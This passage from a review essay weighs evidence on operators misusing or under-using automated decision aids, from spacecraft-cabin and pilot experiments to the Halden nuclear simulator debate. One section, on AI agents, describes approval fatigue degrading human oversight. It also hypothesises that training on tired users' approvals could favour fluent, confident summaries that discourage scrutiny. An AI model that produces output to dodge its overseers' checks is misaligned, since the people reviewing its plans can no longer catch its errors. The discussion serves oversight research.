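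Performance was significantly worse when the human and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Kaber and Endsley suggest that the students may have been overloaded. That seems reasonable and fits Bainbridge's earlier warning about computer aiding, since the person has to both think up a plan and compare it with the computer's.

Automating the implementation helped most while everything worked and hurt recovery when it failed, as the lumberjack effect predicts. But students had lower workload and higher situation awareness when the computer selected the option, which counts against the view that handing over a choice always reduces awareness. With so many targets to watch, students may have had more time to look when they didn't have to choose between them. Clicking on boxes is also a very different task from diagnosing a leak.

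### When a weaker aid makes fewer errors

Even if the lumberjack effect is real, whether a weaker aid is better still depends on how often the aid fails and how much harm the resulting errors do.

Here is an invented example. With a modest aid, a crew handles 10 per cent of cases wrongly when the aid is working and 20 per cent when it fails. With a strong aid, the figures are 4 per cent and 60 per cent. The strong aid therefore prevents six errors in every 100 routine cases and adds 40 in every 100 cases where it fails. If *p* is the share of cases in which the aid fails, the modest aid produces fewer errors when

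0.40 × *p* > 0.06 × (1 − *p*)

The crew would make more errors with the strong aid than with the modest one if the aid failed in more than about 13 per cent of cases. In 1,000 cases with 50 aid failures, the crew would make 68 errors with the strong aid and 105 with the modest one. With 200 failures, it would make 152 errors with the strong aid and 120 with the modest one.

If each extra error under aid failure is ten times as harmful as a routine one, the 0.40 becomes 4, and the modest aid is better once failures exceed about 1.5 per cent of cases. If the aid fails only once in 1,000 cases, the extra errors would have to be about 150 times as harmful for the modest aid to be better. That is conceivable in a nuclear plant, where a routine error might waste an hour and a mishandled failure might damage the reactor. It is harder to believe in a clinic where a missed diagnosis is serious whether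 or not the aid caused it.

The calculation also treats the 60 per cent as fixed, but the figure probably rises as failures become rarer, because more of the crew will never have seen one. Improving an aid's reliability would then bring less benefit than the formula implies.

### Aids that stop short of a recommendation

The remedy is to leave more of the decision with the operator. An aid for the leaking plant could just show the pressures, flows and sump level on one screen. It could instead name the likely fault and leave the response to the crew. Or it could work from the crew's own reasoning, so that a supervisor who suspects loop 3 can ask for the readings for and against that suspicion.

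Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tried an approach of this kind with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an alternative airport when a flight could not reach its destination. All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with weather, runway and fuel information. One group of eight had only the table, and saw it only once an emergency had begun. A second group also received up to three recommended airports at that point. A third group had continuous support, in which the system highlighted possible problems at nearby airports during normal flight and adjusted the highlights in an emergency, without recommending an airport. The fourth group had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

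The most revealing scenario was a flight to Hamburg, whose airport had closed. The system favoured Hanover, which looked sensible, but it did not account for the other aircraft that would be diverting there. The experimenters had told the pilots that the system considered only what was in the table. Even so, six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, compared with one of the eight who had only the table. Four pilots with continuous support did the same, as did three with both kinds of help.

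Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically reliable. The study therefore shows that recommendations can narrow a professional's thinking, but it is weak evidence that continuous support prevents this. Several pilots also found it hard to ignore a red highlight on a slightly wet runway, even though they considered the runway harmless.

Pilots with continuous support tended to reason forward from the situation to an airport, while those with only recommendations more often started from the system's answer and looked for objections. Zhang and colleagues propose building on the first pattern with "process-oriented support", in which the system helps with the difficult parts of reaching a decision and gives any recommendation late, to confirm or challenge what the operator already thinks. For these pilots the difficult part was gathering information, and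 30 of the 32 said the quick overview was the system's main benefit. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

Pilots lost less by doing without a recommendation than the lumberjack effect would suggest. After an engine failure, when the system's advice was good, pilots with continuous support decided about 99 seconds faster than those with the plain table. Recommendations alone saved about 85 seconds, and the combination saved about 119. Reviewing a recommendation also takes time, and pilots who had already surveyed the airports had less left to review. This advantage depended on a quiet period beforehand. When an emergency disrupted the pilots' preparations, some went back to starting from the system's recommendation.

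The first cabin experiment shows the drawback of withholding a diagnosis more clearly. Students without a diagnosis got about 9 per cent of the ordinary faults wrong, while students with one got almost none wrong. By a rough calculation from those results, removing the diagnosis would reduce total errors only if the aid were wrong in at least about one case in five. Few organisations would buy an aid that was wrong that often. The case for withholding a diagnosis therefore has to rest on the severity of the errors that a wrong one causes, or on the loss of skills over years, which a two-day experiment can't measure.

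Less automation also does not reliably help when advice is wrong. In *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills compared two simulated aids for diagnosing and treating forearm fractures in children. One recommended a diagnosis and treatment and explained why. The other, which was less automated, let users test and compare their own hypotheses. Eleven doctors and ten medical students used both aids, whose outputs were deliberately wrong in some cases. De Vries and colleagues had expected the change to affect the two groups differently, but the results supported none of the study's hypotheses. Students, unlike doctors, seemed to do worse on the misleading cases with the less automated aid. With 21 people this could easily be chance, though it makes sense that testing hypotheses is more useful to someone who knows which ones to test.

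### The same problem with AI agents

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps, and people delegate more to them than to any diagnostic aid. Users often supervise an agent by approving a plan or action it proposes, which puts them in much the same position as a crew deciding whether to accept "isolate loop 2".

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs, an effect they describe as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them. It also asks for permission so often that people stop reading the requests (approval fatigue). People also get less practice at the underlying work, so they become worse at recognising a bad plan.

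The paper also describes a mechanism that older automation lacked. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent has done well and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. The paper does not test this hypothesis.

Mitchell and colleagues consider transparency necessary but insufficient. Explanations can be wrong or can anchor the reader, and using them takes the same attention and judgement that heavy use of agents erodes. They recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval, so that people spend their attention on decisions that need it. They also suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's, do some of the work unaided, and take breaks or rotate between tasks. Finally, they propose planting known errors to see whether users catch them.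 The second cabin experiment gives some reason to think planted errors would help, since students who had already met one wrong diagnosis rarely followed another.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a longer plan, and that agents are changing too fast for users to form stable habits. The second point is weaker, because fast change might also keep users wary. They argue from earlier research, some of it about chatbots or based on developers' accounts of their own boredom. This makes the extension from control rooms to agents plausible, but the paper does not measure how large the effect is. They also acknowledge the practical obstacle that people may dislike systems that make them rely less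 on the machine.

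## The view that distrust and under-use are the larger loss

On this view, operators lose more by rejecting or discounting correct advice than by following wrong advice, and distrust is a main reason they reject or discount it. Hidden reasoning and heavy delegation mainly explain why operators follow wrong advice.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley drew attention to both misuse and disuse of automation in a 1997 article, *Humans and Automation*. A typical case of disuse is switching off an alarm because it gives so many false warnings. In January 1987 a freight crew in Maryland ran past a stop signal into the path of a passenger train, and 16 people died. Investigators found tape over the whistle that should have warned the crew. The crew had also been smoking marijuana, so the muffled whistle was only part of the cause.

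The case for worrying more about disuse starts with the fact that a reliable aid gives far more right advice than wrong. If an aid gets 95 of 100 diagnoses right, a crew that accepts all the wrong ones and rejects one in five of the right ones will follow five bad diagnoses and reject 19 good ones. Rejecting a good diagnosis doesn't always lead to an error, though. A crew that ignores "coolant leak, loop 2" and then finds the leak itself has lost only time. The harm from disuse therefore depends on how well the crew would do alone.

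### How trust forms

Bonnie Muir applied theories of trust between people to decision aids in a 1987 article. In those theories, trust begins when we can predict what someone will do. It grows into a belief that they are dependable, and finally into faith that they will cope with situations we have not yet seen them in. Muir and Neville Moray later studied trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where people could run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), summarising such experiments in *Understanding Is Key*, report that the automation's competence was the best predictor of overall trust, and that small errors could greatly reduce trust even when they did no harm.

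John Lee and Moray, using a similar plant, found that trust dropped after a fault and recovered slowly. They reported in 1994 that whether people chose automatic or manual control depended on how their trust in the automation compared with their confidence in their own skill. By the same logic, a supervisor who only modestly trusts the leak software may still follow it when less sure of their own judgment, and one who overrates their own skill may reject a better aid.

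Mary Dzindolet and colleagues defined disuse as distrusting an aid that is more accurate than the operator, and misuse as trusting one that is less accurate, according to Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024). By that standard, a crew that accepts a wrong diagnosis from an aid that is generally more accurate than they are has not misused it.

Lee and Katrina See proposed in 2004 that people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information: its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works and whether its method suits the situation), and its purpose (what its designers built it for). A supervisor might know that the leak software is right nine times in ten, that it compares the flow into and out of each loop, and that its designers meant it for steady running rather than start-up. With an opaque aid, the supervisor can judge only performance,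 so each visible error strongly affects trust.

Trust seems to depend more on the automation than on the user. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found an average correlation of 0.41 between trust and characteristics of the automation, compared with 0.16 for characteristics of the user. It had too few studies to estimate the effect of the surroundings.

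### How errors break it

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had people search photographs for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated detector. People expected the detector to be good, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted, so explaining an aid's errors can lead people to rely on it too much instead of too little.

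The kind of error an aid makes also affects trust. Poornima Madhavan and colleagues found in 2006 that people lost more trust in an aid that missed easy targets than in one that missed only difficult ones. They then disagreed with it more on the difficult targets, where they needed it most, and performed worse. They inferred that an aid that missed easy targets would also miss difficult ones. That inference is probably right about a person but can be wrong about a machine, which may find difficult what people find easy. Someone who could see how the aid worked might know when the inference fails.

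False alarms are the most common errors in many warning systems, mainly because real faults are rare rather than because the systems are poorly engineered. Suppose an aid checks a cooling system 1,000 times and there is a leak during one of those checks. The aid catches 99 per cent of leaks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other checks. It will sound about 11 alarms, ten of them false. A crew that has learned to wait before responding is well calibrated, but it will respond late to the one real leak. Showing the aid's reasons would not change how rare leaks are, though it might help the crew dismiss false alarms faster.

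Operators seem to adjust to these odds rather than distrust the automation across the board. In a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Schuler found that people more often accepted alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms were true. They also accepted silence more readily when it was more often right, and they cross-checked more when the automation did worse.

Researchers disagree about whether false alarms do more damage than missed events. Stephen Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms did more damage, partly because people who had heard many of them also relied less on the aid when it was silent. Madhavan and colleagues found similar effects for both kinds of error. In Schuler's data, misses seemed to affect cross-checking slightly more than false alarms did, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

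### What the best use of an aid would achieve

Signal detection theory can be used to measure how much good advice people waste. It describes yes-or-no judgements, such as whether loop 2 is leaking, made on uncertain evidence. The evidence varies from case to case but is stronger, on average, when there is a leak. Sensitivity, written d′, is the gap between the averages with and without a leak, in standard deviations, so a d′ of 0 means guessing. An observer answers "leak" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. If the cut-off is halfway between the averages, the observer is unbiased and right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

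Say the crew has a d′ of 1 and the aid a d′ of 2, that their errors are independent, and that leaks are present half the time. If the aid reports how strong its evidence is, the best strategy is to add the two sets of evidence together, weighting each by its own d′. The gap between the averages becomes 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and the standard deviation becomes √(1² + 2²) = √5, so the joint sensitivity is 5/√5, or 2.24. In general,

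d′(best) = √(d′(human)² + d′(aid)²)

An aid that answers only yes or no gives the crew less information. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a 2025 experiment, includes an approximation for such aids that subtracts 0.3 × d′(human) × d′(aid) under the square root. With this approximation, the best joint sensitivity is about 2.1.

| How the crew decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
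| Ignores the aid | 69% |
| Follows the aid on a random half of cases | 77% |
| Always follows the aid | 84% |
| Makes the best use of a yes-or-no answer | 85% |
| Makes the best use of graded evidence | 87% |

If the crew follows the aid half the time, it makes about 23 errors in 100 cases. In about 13 of these, the crew overrules the aid when the aid is right. In about five, it follows the aid when its own judgement is right, and in the other five both are wrong. Disuse therefore causes more errors than misuse in this example, even though the crew follows the aid as often as its own judgement.

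A crew that uses this aid perfectly improves on blind acceptance by only one to three points. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, conclude more generally that the gain from combining a person with a yes-or-no aid is often very small, especially when one is much better than the other, and that adding a person to a very good aid can make the result worse. They also point out that an aid may be useful in ways their analysis leaves out, such as helping the user keep track of the situation.

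In a control room, the crew and the aid often read the same sensors, so their errors are not independent and the crew can add even less than the model predicts. But the crew may know something the aid was never given, such as that a technician is working on loop 3. The model also weights all errors equally, though they are rarely equally serious.

### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared real performance with this kind of benchmark. In three experiments, 113 people played geologists sorting a fictional mineral and judged whether random-dot images were mostly orange or mostly blue. They did 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. The instructions stated the aid's accuracy, and after every trial the screen showed whether their answer was correct.

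People were right about 84 per cent of the time alone and about 90 per cent with the aid. They would have done better by following the aid every time. The joint sensitivity of person and aid was a little higher than if a coin toss had settled each disagreement, but far below the best possible.

In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence. People could simply have deferred to the aid when the number was high and overruled it when the number was low, but they did no better with the number than without it. A points system in the third experiment made no clear difference either. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people ignored the number to save effort. In a later paper, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, they also found that the format of the aid's cues did not affect how much people depended on it.

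The most plausible account of what people were doing is that they moved their cut-off in the direction of the aid's answer, but not far enough. If the aid is right with probability *p* and errors are equally costly, an operator should move the cut-off by

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / d′(human)

For the crew in the example, whose aid is right 84 per cent of the time, this is about 1.7 standard deviations. When the aid signals a leak, the crew should answer "no leak" only if its own evidence is strongly against one, which would happen about three times in 100. People in the dot experiments moved their cut-offs only about half as far as they should have.

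The formula implies that the ideal shift grows as the aid gets better and as the operator's own judgement gets worse. If people make roughly the same modest shift in all circumstances, they should lose the most potential benefit when the aid is most useful. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found this pattern for the aid's accuracy, using aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 per cent of the time. People used the least accurate aid almost optimally, though it could offer little help, and used the more accurate ones inefficiently.

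In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) tested whether people rely more on a diagnostic aid when it is more reliable or when the task is harder. They had 127 people do a detection task with and without an aid, and varied the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid from person to person. Performance with the aid was always below what the best possible use of its yes-or-no answers would have achieved. It fell furthest short with the most reliable aid and with the most difficult task, and the loss in accuracy was substantial. The researchers conclude that people fail to rely more on an aid when it improves or when they need it more.

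This is strong evidence that under-use is common, but it weakens the claim that opacity causes it. The experiment varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty, not how much the aid disclosed, so greater opacity cannot explain why people wasted the most with the best aid. In the dot experiments, people knew the aid's record and could see when it was wrong, but they did not see its reasons. Seeing them might have helped, but people can clearly give an aid too little weight even when they know how reliable it is.

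It is also unclear whether distrust causes disuse. Even without advice from a machine, people adjust their cut-offs for reporting a target too little when the experimenter changes how often targets appear or the penalties for errors. Disuse may partly reflect this general tendency to under-adjust. Working with a machine does seem to make the problem worse, since McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, found that people combined their judgements with an aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

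These results seem to conflict with the spacecraft-cabin experiments, where students accepted nearly all the right diagnoses and 18 of 42 followed a wrong one. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone looking at coloured dots forms an opinion within a second or so, without effort, and is reluctant to give it up. A cabin student had to open several readings to form an opinion, and accepting the diagnosis saved that work. The dot aid also erred about once in 14 trials, often enough for people to remember, while the cabin aid had been right every time before its wrong diagnosis. If so, disuse should be the larger problem where operators can judge quickly for themselves and often see the aid err. Misuse should be the larger problem where checking is laborious and errors are rare, which seems closer to the situation in a control room with a good diagnostic aid.

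Professionals can also fail to benefit from an aid. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a diagnostic aid improved detection by novices but not by certified screeners, who were much better to begin with. The screeners may have underused the aid, but they could equally have had little to gain from it.

### Signallers who overrule an automatic system

Balfe and colleagues studied trust among railway signallers who had used the same automation for years. The system, Automatic Route Setting, uses the timetable to set train routes on parts of the British network and decides which late train goes first. It does not show which route it will set next. Signallers can turn it off, but they more often set a route themselves before the system does, or block the system from one stretch of track. Because the system acts rather than advises, the study is relevant to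 diagnostic aids only for what it suggests about opacity and trust.

A researcher watched 21 signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes at a time, noting every five seconds what they were doing. All had at least five years' experience with the system. The signallers then rated 19 statements, such as "I understand how ARS works". On average they spent 48 per cent of the time only monitoring and 9 per cent intervening. The time spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 per cent, even though conditions at each workstation were similar from one observation to the next.

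The signallers' overall trust in the system was neutral. They agreed that it did well in normal running but thought it did badly during disruption. Most considered it less competent than themselves, yet a signaller chose to work without it in only one of the 24 observation sessions.

Signallers who intervened least reported more trust in the system than those who intervened most. They were also more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Ratings of its competence did not differ between the groups. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability once a system is reliable enough for safety-critical work.

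That is the best evidence here for a link between opacity and disuse, but it is weak. The main comparison involved 13 people, and the analysis tested many statements, so a few differences would have appeared by chance. Every signaller used the same opaque system, so the differences in understanding came from something other than the display, perhaps practice. Balfe and colleagues also count interventions as disuse without knowing whether the system's choice would have been right. Some of the signallers who intervened often may have been good at their job and preventing delays.

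### Why a trust rating does not predict reliance

The signallers' ratings matched their behaviour to some degree, but a US Army experiment found no such match. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators handle four simulated tasks at once: monitoring systems, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing resources. Automation could take over any task if the aviators switched it on themselves or accepted a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

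Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they rated their trust in this system. Those who were generally more trusting gave the system higher ratings, but neither score predicted how much they used it. The difference in reliability had no detectable effect either.

Use depended instead on the task and the workload. Aviators switched the automation on themselves in 59 of 68 trials for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only about 25 of 68 for radio calls or monitoring. They accepted more prompts when they reported a higher workload. Greater use of the automation was associated with higher scores, so aviators who used it little probably performed worse as a result, whatever they thought of the system.

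With 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect of trust, and the automation did the tasks rather than advising on them. But the result fits the weak correlation between trust and reliance that Wickens describes. That correlation is probably weak in part because a questionnaire records one overall opinion, while reliance is a series of separate decisions, each with its own workload and risks. The signallers would presumably report different levels of trust for normal running and for a disrupted evening.

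The gap matters for remedies because many designers hope to improve reliance by correcting trust. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports a direct test in which people managed uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated recommendations. Whenever their trust was inappropriate, some participants received a message telling them to take their time and check the displayed information carefully. The message did not help them tell right advice from wrong, but a more transparent display did. This result counts against treating trust as the main way to improve reliance. However, the message was an odd remedy for distrust, because someone who already doubts good advice may need a reason to accept it more than a reminder to check.

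## Whether trained crews in realistic simulators fall out of the loop

Most of the people in these experiments were students. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis in the simulated spacecraft cabin had learned the task within days, worked alone and supervised one small system. A control-room crew has years of training, written procedures and colleagues who may catch a mistake, but it must understand a much more complicated plant. It could plausibly do better or worse than the students.

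Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology think the laboratory results do not carry over. They mainly dispute the lumberjack effect, the claim that more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse.

### The case against relying on student experiments

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning examine the four experiments in the lumberjack meta-analysis whose participants were not students. The results were inconsistent. More automation went with better routine performance among airline pilots and worse routine performance among military personnel, who were doing a task outside their expertise. The other two studies found no reliable difference. Only the study of air traffic controllers compared manual performance after the automation failed, and it found no reliable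 difference there either.

Four mixed results are a weak basis either for concluding that professionals don't fall out of the loop or for predicting what will happen in a nuclear plant. Endsley later noted that one study had six participants and another had three in each condition, and that the trends mostly ran in the predicted direction.

Jamieson and Skraaning also argue more generally that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from interactions nobody can predict from the parts. If so, collecting more data on simple tasks will not produce a rule that works in a control room. They suggest that dropping the four studies would probably make the lumberjack effect more accurate, but only for tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

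They add that practitioners have tried ranking automation by level and given up. Several airlines wrote policies around a fixed hierarchy of levels, then revised them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that no single ranking describes. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This is decent evidence that the rankings are awkward to design with, but it is little help in judging whether operators lose track of what they supervise.

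Results from novices sometimes hold for professionals too. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ran three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks. It reports that it further validated the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. But those experiments involved ordinary control tasks, and coping with failed automation may be different.

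### Searching for crews that had lost track

In the 2018 talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four older studies led by other researchers. The studies were linked to the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme based in Norway.

Automation had an unusually large role in the 2009 study. It took a simulated plant from a cold start to half of full reactor power and did the basic monitoring, while the operators helped when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant, so Jamieson and Skraaning expected them to fall out of the loop.

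Jamieson and Skraaning looked for outliers in the scores for situation awareness and task performance, and used video, simulator logs and interviews. A process expert had also pressed a button during the runs whenever a crew seemed to drop out of the loop, and again when it returned. Plant experts filtered the possible out-of-the-loop events down to 17 probable ones, compared with 127 cases in which the crew seemed to have kept up, and then examined the 17 in detail. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected performance losses did not occur.

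That would surprise anyone who thinks heavy automation reliably causes such losses. However, each round of filtering could only remove candidates, and a crew that misunderstood the plant but happened to do the right thing might never have entered the list. The experiment also did not vary the degree of automation, so we cannot tell whether 17 probable events was more or fewer than a manual plant would have produced.

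For the 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six realistic scenarios and classified each as high or low in automation and in complexity. The study did not run the same scenario with more and less automation, because its designers thought that automation and the work are so entangled in real plants that separating them gives artificial results. Any difference between scenarios could then come from the automation or from the events, and the reanalysis gave ambiguous results.

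Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the experts' classifications against the simulator's records. For each scenario they counted the automatic devices involved, such as controllers that hold a temperature steady and programs that switch groups of components on or off. They also added up how long the devices were active and, for some indexes, subtracted the work operators did by hand. Depending on the index, the scenarios could be ranked in almost any order, and no index reproduced the experts' classification.

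If two controllers run for 30 minutes each in one scenario and five programs run for two minutes each in another, the second scenario has more automatic devices, but the first has six times as many minutes of automatic activity. Jamieson and Skraaning wonder whether the level of automation is an abstraction with no basis in reality. That seems too strong for a single diagnostic aid. A screen that displays "isolate loop 2" under a diagnosis clearly does more of the crew's work than one that displays only the diagnosis, even if nobody can score the whole plant's level of automation.

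### Two experiments with automated procedures

Nuclear operators do much of their work from written procedures. A computerised procedure system guides them through the steps and, in its more automated forms, carries out some itself. Two experiments in 2002 varied how much of this work the computer did, so they are the most direct tests among the four studies.

The first used a simulator at the French utility EDF. More automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but the degree of automation had no detectable effect on performance after a failure, on situation awareness or on workload. But most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the system. Jamieson and Skraaning mention all of this, yet their summary table lists the participants as licensed operators.

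The second experiment, published in full in 2020, put eight crews of three professional operators in Halden's own simulator. Each crew worked under four degrees of automation. One was manual, and in the other three the procedure system took over progressively more of the work.

Each scenario began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves controlled by them had closed. One relief valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not go on to its next step. The crew was supposed to isolate the stuck valve by shutting a second valve, the block valve. A further disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, and an automatic reactor shutdown each brought the relief system into use again. Each time, the crew had to deal with the stuck valve before the plant lost too much coolant.

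| Measure | Change as automation increased | What the lumberjack effect predicts after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | None detected | Slower |
| Task performance | None detected | Worse |
| Situation awareness, by questionnaire | Rose | Lower |
| Operators' ratings of how well they and the automation cooperated | Fell | Disputed |
| Operators' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop difficulties | Got worse | Disputed |

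Workload did not change detectably either. Measured awareness rose by a large amount, and Jamieson and Skraaning calculated that the degree of automation accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in the scores. They concluded that the lumberjack effect has little to offer the designers of complex systems.

### What Wickens and colleagues objected to

Three of the researchers behind the meta-analysis helped write the reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). In it, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues welcomed an experiment with professionals but denied that it tested their claim.

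Wickens and colleagues mainly objected that the fault was in the plant, where a valve stuck, while the procedure system kept working. They think a more automated aid might well help a crew manage such a fault, so it would be no surprise if performance held up.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve had stopped the automation from proceeding, which is how automation often fails in practice. Endsley, who otherwise sided with Wickens, agreed with them on this. Wickens's own definition of failure includes unexpected behaviour, which also weakens the objection. Still, the objection holds for diagnostic aids, because the procedure system stopped but never identified the wrong valve as stuck. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how crews take over from automation that can't continue. It doesn't show whether they would have followed a confident wrong diagnosis, as many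 of the cabin students did.

Wickens and colleagues also rejected the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the experimenters scored these ratings against those of plant experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues added that the scores partly reflect general knowledge of the plant.

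The second half of this objection is weaker than it looks, because the same crews worked under all four conditions in random order, and their general knowledge should not have grown just because the computer did more. The automated conditions seem to have improved their judgement of what mattered. But the first half is hard to answer. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that nobody has properly validated any measure of awareness for process control, and that theirs was developed from an earlier eye-movement measure whose scores had correlated with those from an established test. That correlation supports the eye-movement measure more than the questionnaire. The rise in awareness is therefore poor evidence that the crews were better informed about the plant's current state, though it does count against the claim that automation had left them with no idea what was going on.

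The operators' own ratings followed the predicted trend, and Wickens and colleagues accused Jamieson and Skraaning of playing them down because they did not fit. They asked why anyone would collect the ratings if designers could learn nothing from them. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who joined the debate in 2024, also thought the ratings important, because experts often know when a job is about to become more than they can handle. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lumberjack effect includes no prediction about opinions, and that the operators may have disliked the new system or been unused to it.

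The ratings seem to show that the crews found the more automated procedures harder to work with, which is useful for designers to know. They are weaker evidence that the crews had lost track of what the plant was doing, because Endsley's own finding that people judge their awareness very poorly applies to professionals' complaints as much as to their confidence.

The critics were largely right that the original experiment had low statistical power. By a standard calculation, eight crews give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if the difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. The experiment could miss a smaller loss, which could matter a great deal in a nuclear plant. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that power may have been somewhat weak. They then added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments,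 which by their calculation raised the power to 94 per cent, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. This is their best answer to any of the objections, and it makes a large effect unlikely, though the power figure depends on the effect size they assumed.

The last objection was that the experiment did not measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning had themselves stated. Without that measure, researchers cannot test the whole trade-off, in which crews are supposed to perform better in normal running but worse after a failure. They can still test the predicted loss after a failure separately. Confusingly, the 2018 tables appear to list the experiment's null result under routine performance, whereas the 2020 article treats it as performance under failure.

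In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to all five points and did not soften their conclusion. Their experiment supports the claim that the predicted loss did not appear in a realistic setting, but it is not enough to support the stronger claim that the lumberjack effect has little to offer designers.

### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to write *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that researchers define failure either so narrowly that only a breakdown of the aid itself qualifies, or so broadly that any surprise does. Their alternative sorts failures by how they come about, and Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, sets out the categories:

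- Elementary failures are faults in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
- Systemic failures arise from its connections with other equipment, as when a bad sensor misleads it or two automatic systems work against each other.
- Breakdowns of interaction come from a poor match with the operator, for example when the automation hides what it is doing or gives misleading support.
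- Human and organisational slips include faulty set-up and inadequate training.

The leak software could wrongly display "coolant leak, loop 2" for any of these reasons, and a crew might cope with each differently. If the software has lost power, the crew can tell from the blank screen, but if a sensor is misreading, both the diagnosis and the evidence for it may look sound. Most experiments have used a narrow range of failures. When Kanaan and Donmez applied the categories to research on automated driving, they found only two studies of systemic failures.

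Fifteen commentaries followed. Mumaw argued in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that human-factors researchers should concentrate on whether the interface shows what the automation is doing, regardless of what has gone wrong inside it. Endsley objected that there was no evidence that people respond differently to the categories. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that point and said their current experiments were meant to test whether people do.

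Most of Endsley's commentary re-examines the 2020 experiment. Every scenario involved a stuck valve, so the crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first one. Endsley also argued that the crews had no competing tasks and that the procedure display may have been good enough to keep them informed. In Endsley's view, the lumberjack effect means only that failures become more likely to end badly, so a few studies that don't find the effect cannot refute it. Endsley judged that 58 per cent of the 26 aviation accidents and incidents Gawron had collected involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost awareness.

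Jamieson and Skraaning rejected the claim about competing tasks because the crews had to handle several problems that built up in parallel. They had also randomised the order of the conditions, and many crews failed to discover the block-valve solution or to use it again. This addresses the suspicion that the task had become too easy, but it doesn't fully address the point about surprise, because a crew can expect trouble from a valve and still not know what to do about it. If one failure makes professionals warier, as it did the cabin students, repeated failures would hide some of the harm that a first failure does.

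The accidents show that trained crews do lose track of automation, and sometimes die as a result, but accident records can't show how much automation changes the risk. Jamieson and Skraaning say that defenders of the lumberjack effect should either demonstrate it in a realistic setting or change the theory to specify when it applies. Endsley's list of conditions, such as competing tasks and poor displays, already partly specifies this. The Halden group's own work gives some support for including displays. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report benefits from transparency for some kinds of automation.

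### Turbine operators in Sweden

The evidence from field research is less clear. For *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, Andersson (2010) questioned and observed turbine operators at the Swedish nuclear plants Ringhals and Oskarshamn during simulator training and ordinary shifts. An automatic system helps the operators start the turbine, and they can run the start-up manually, in steps or automatically.

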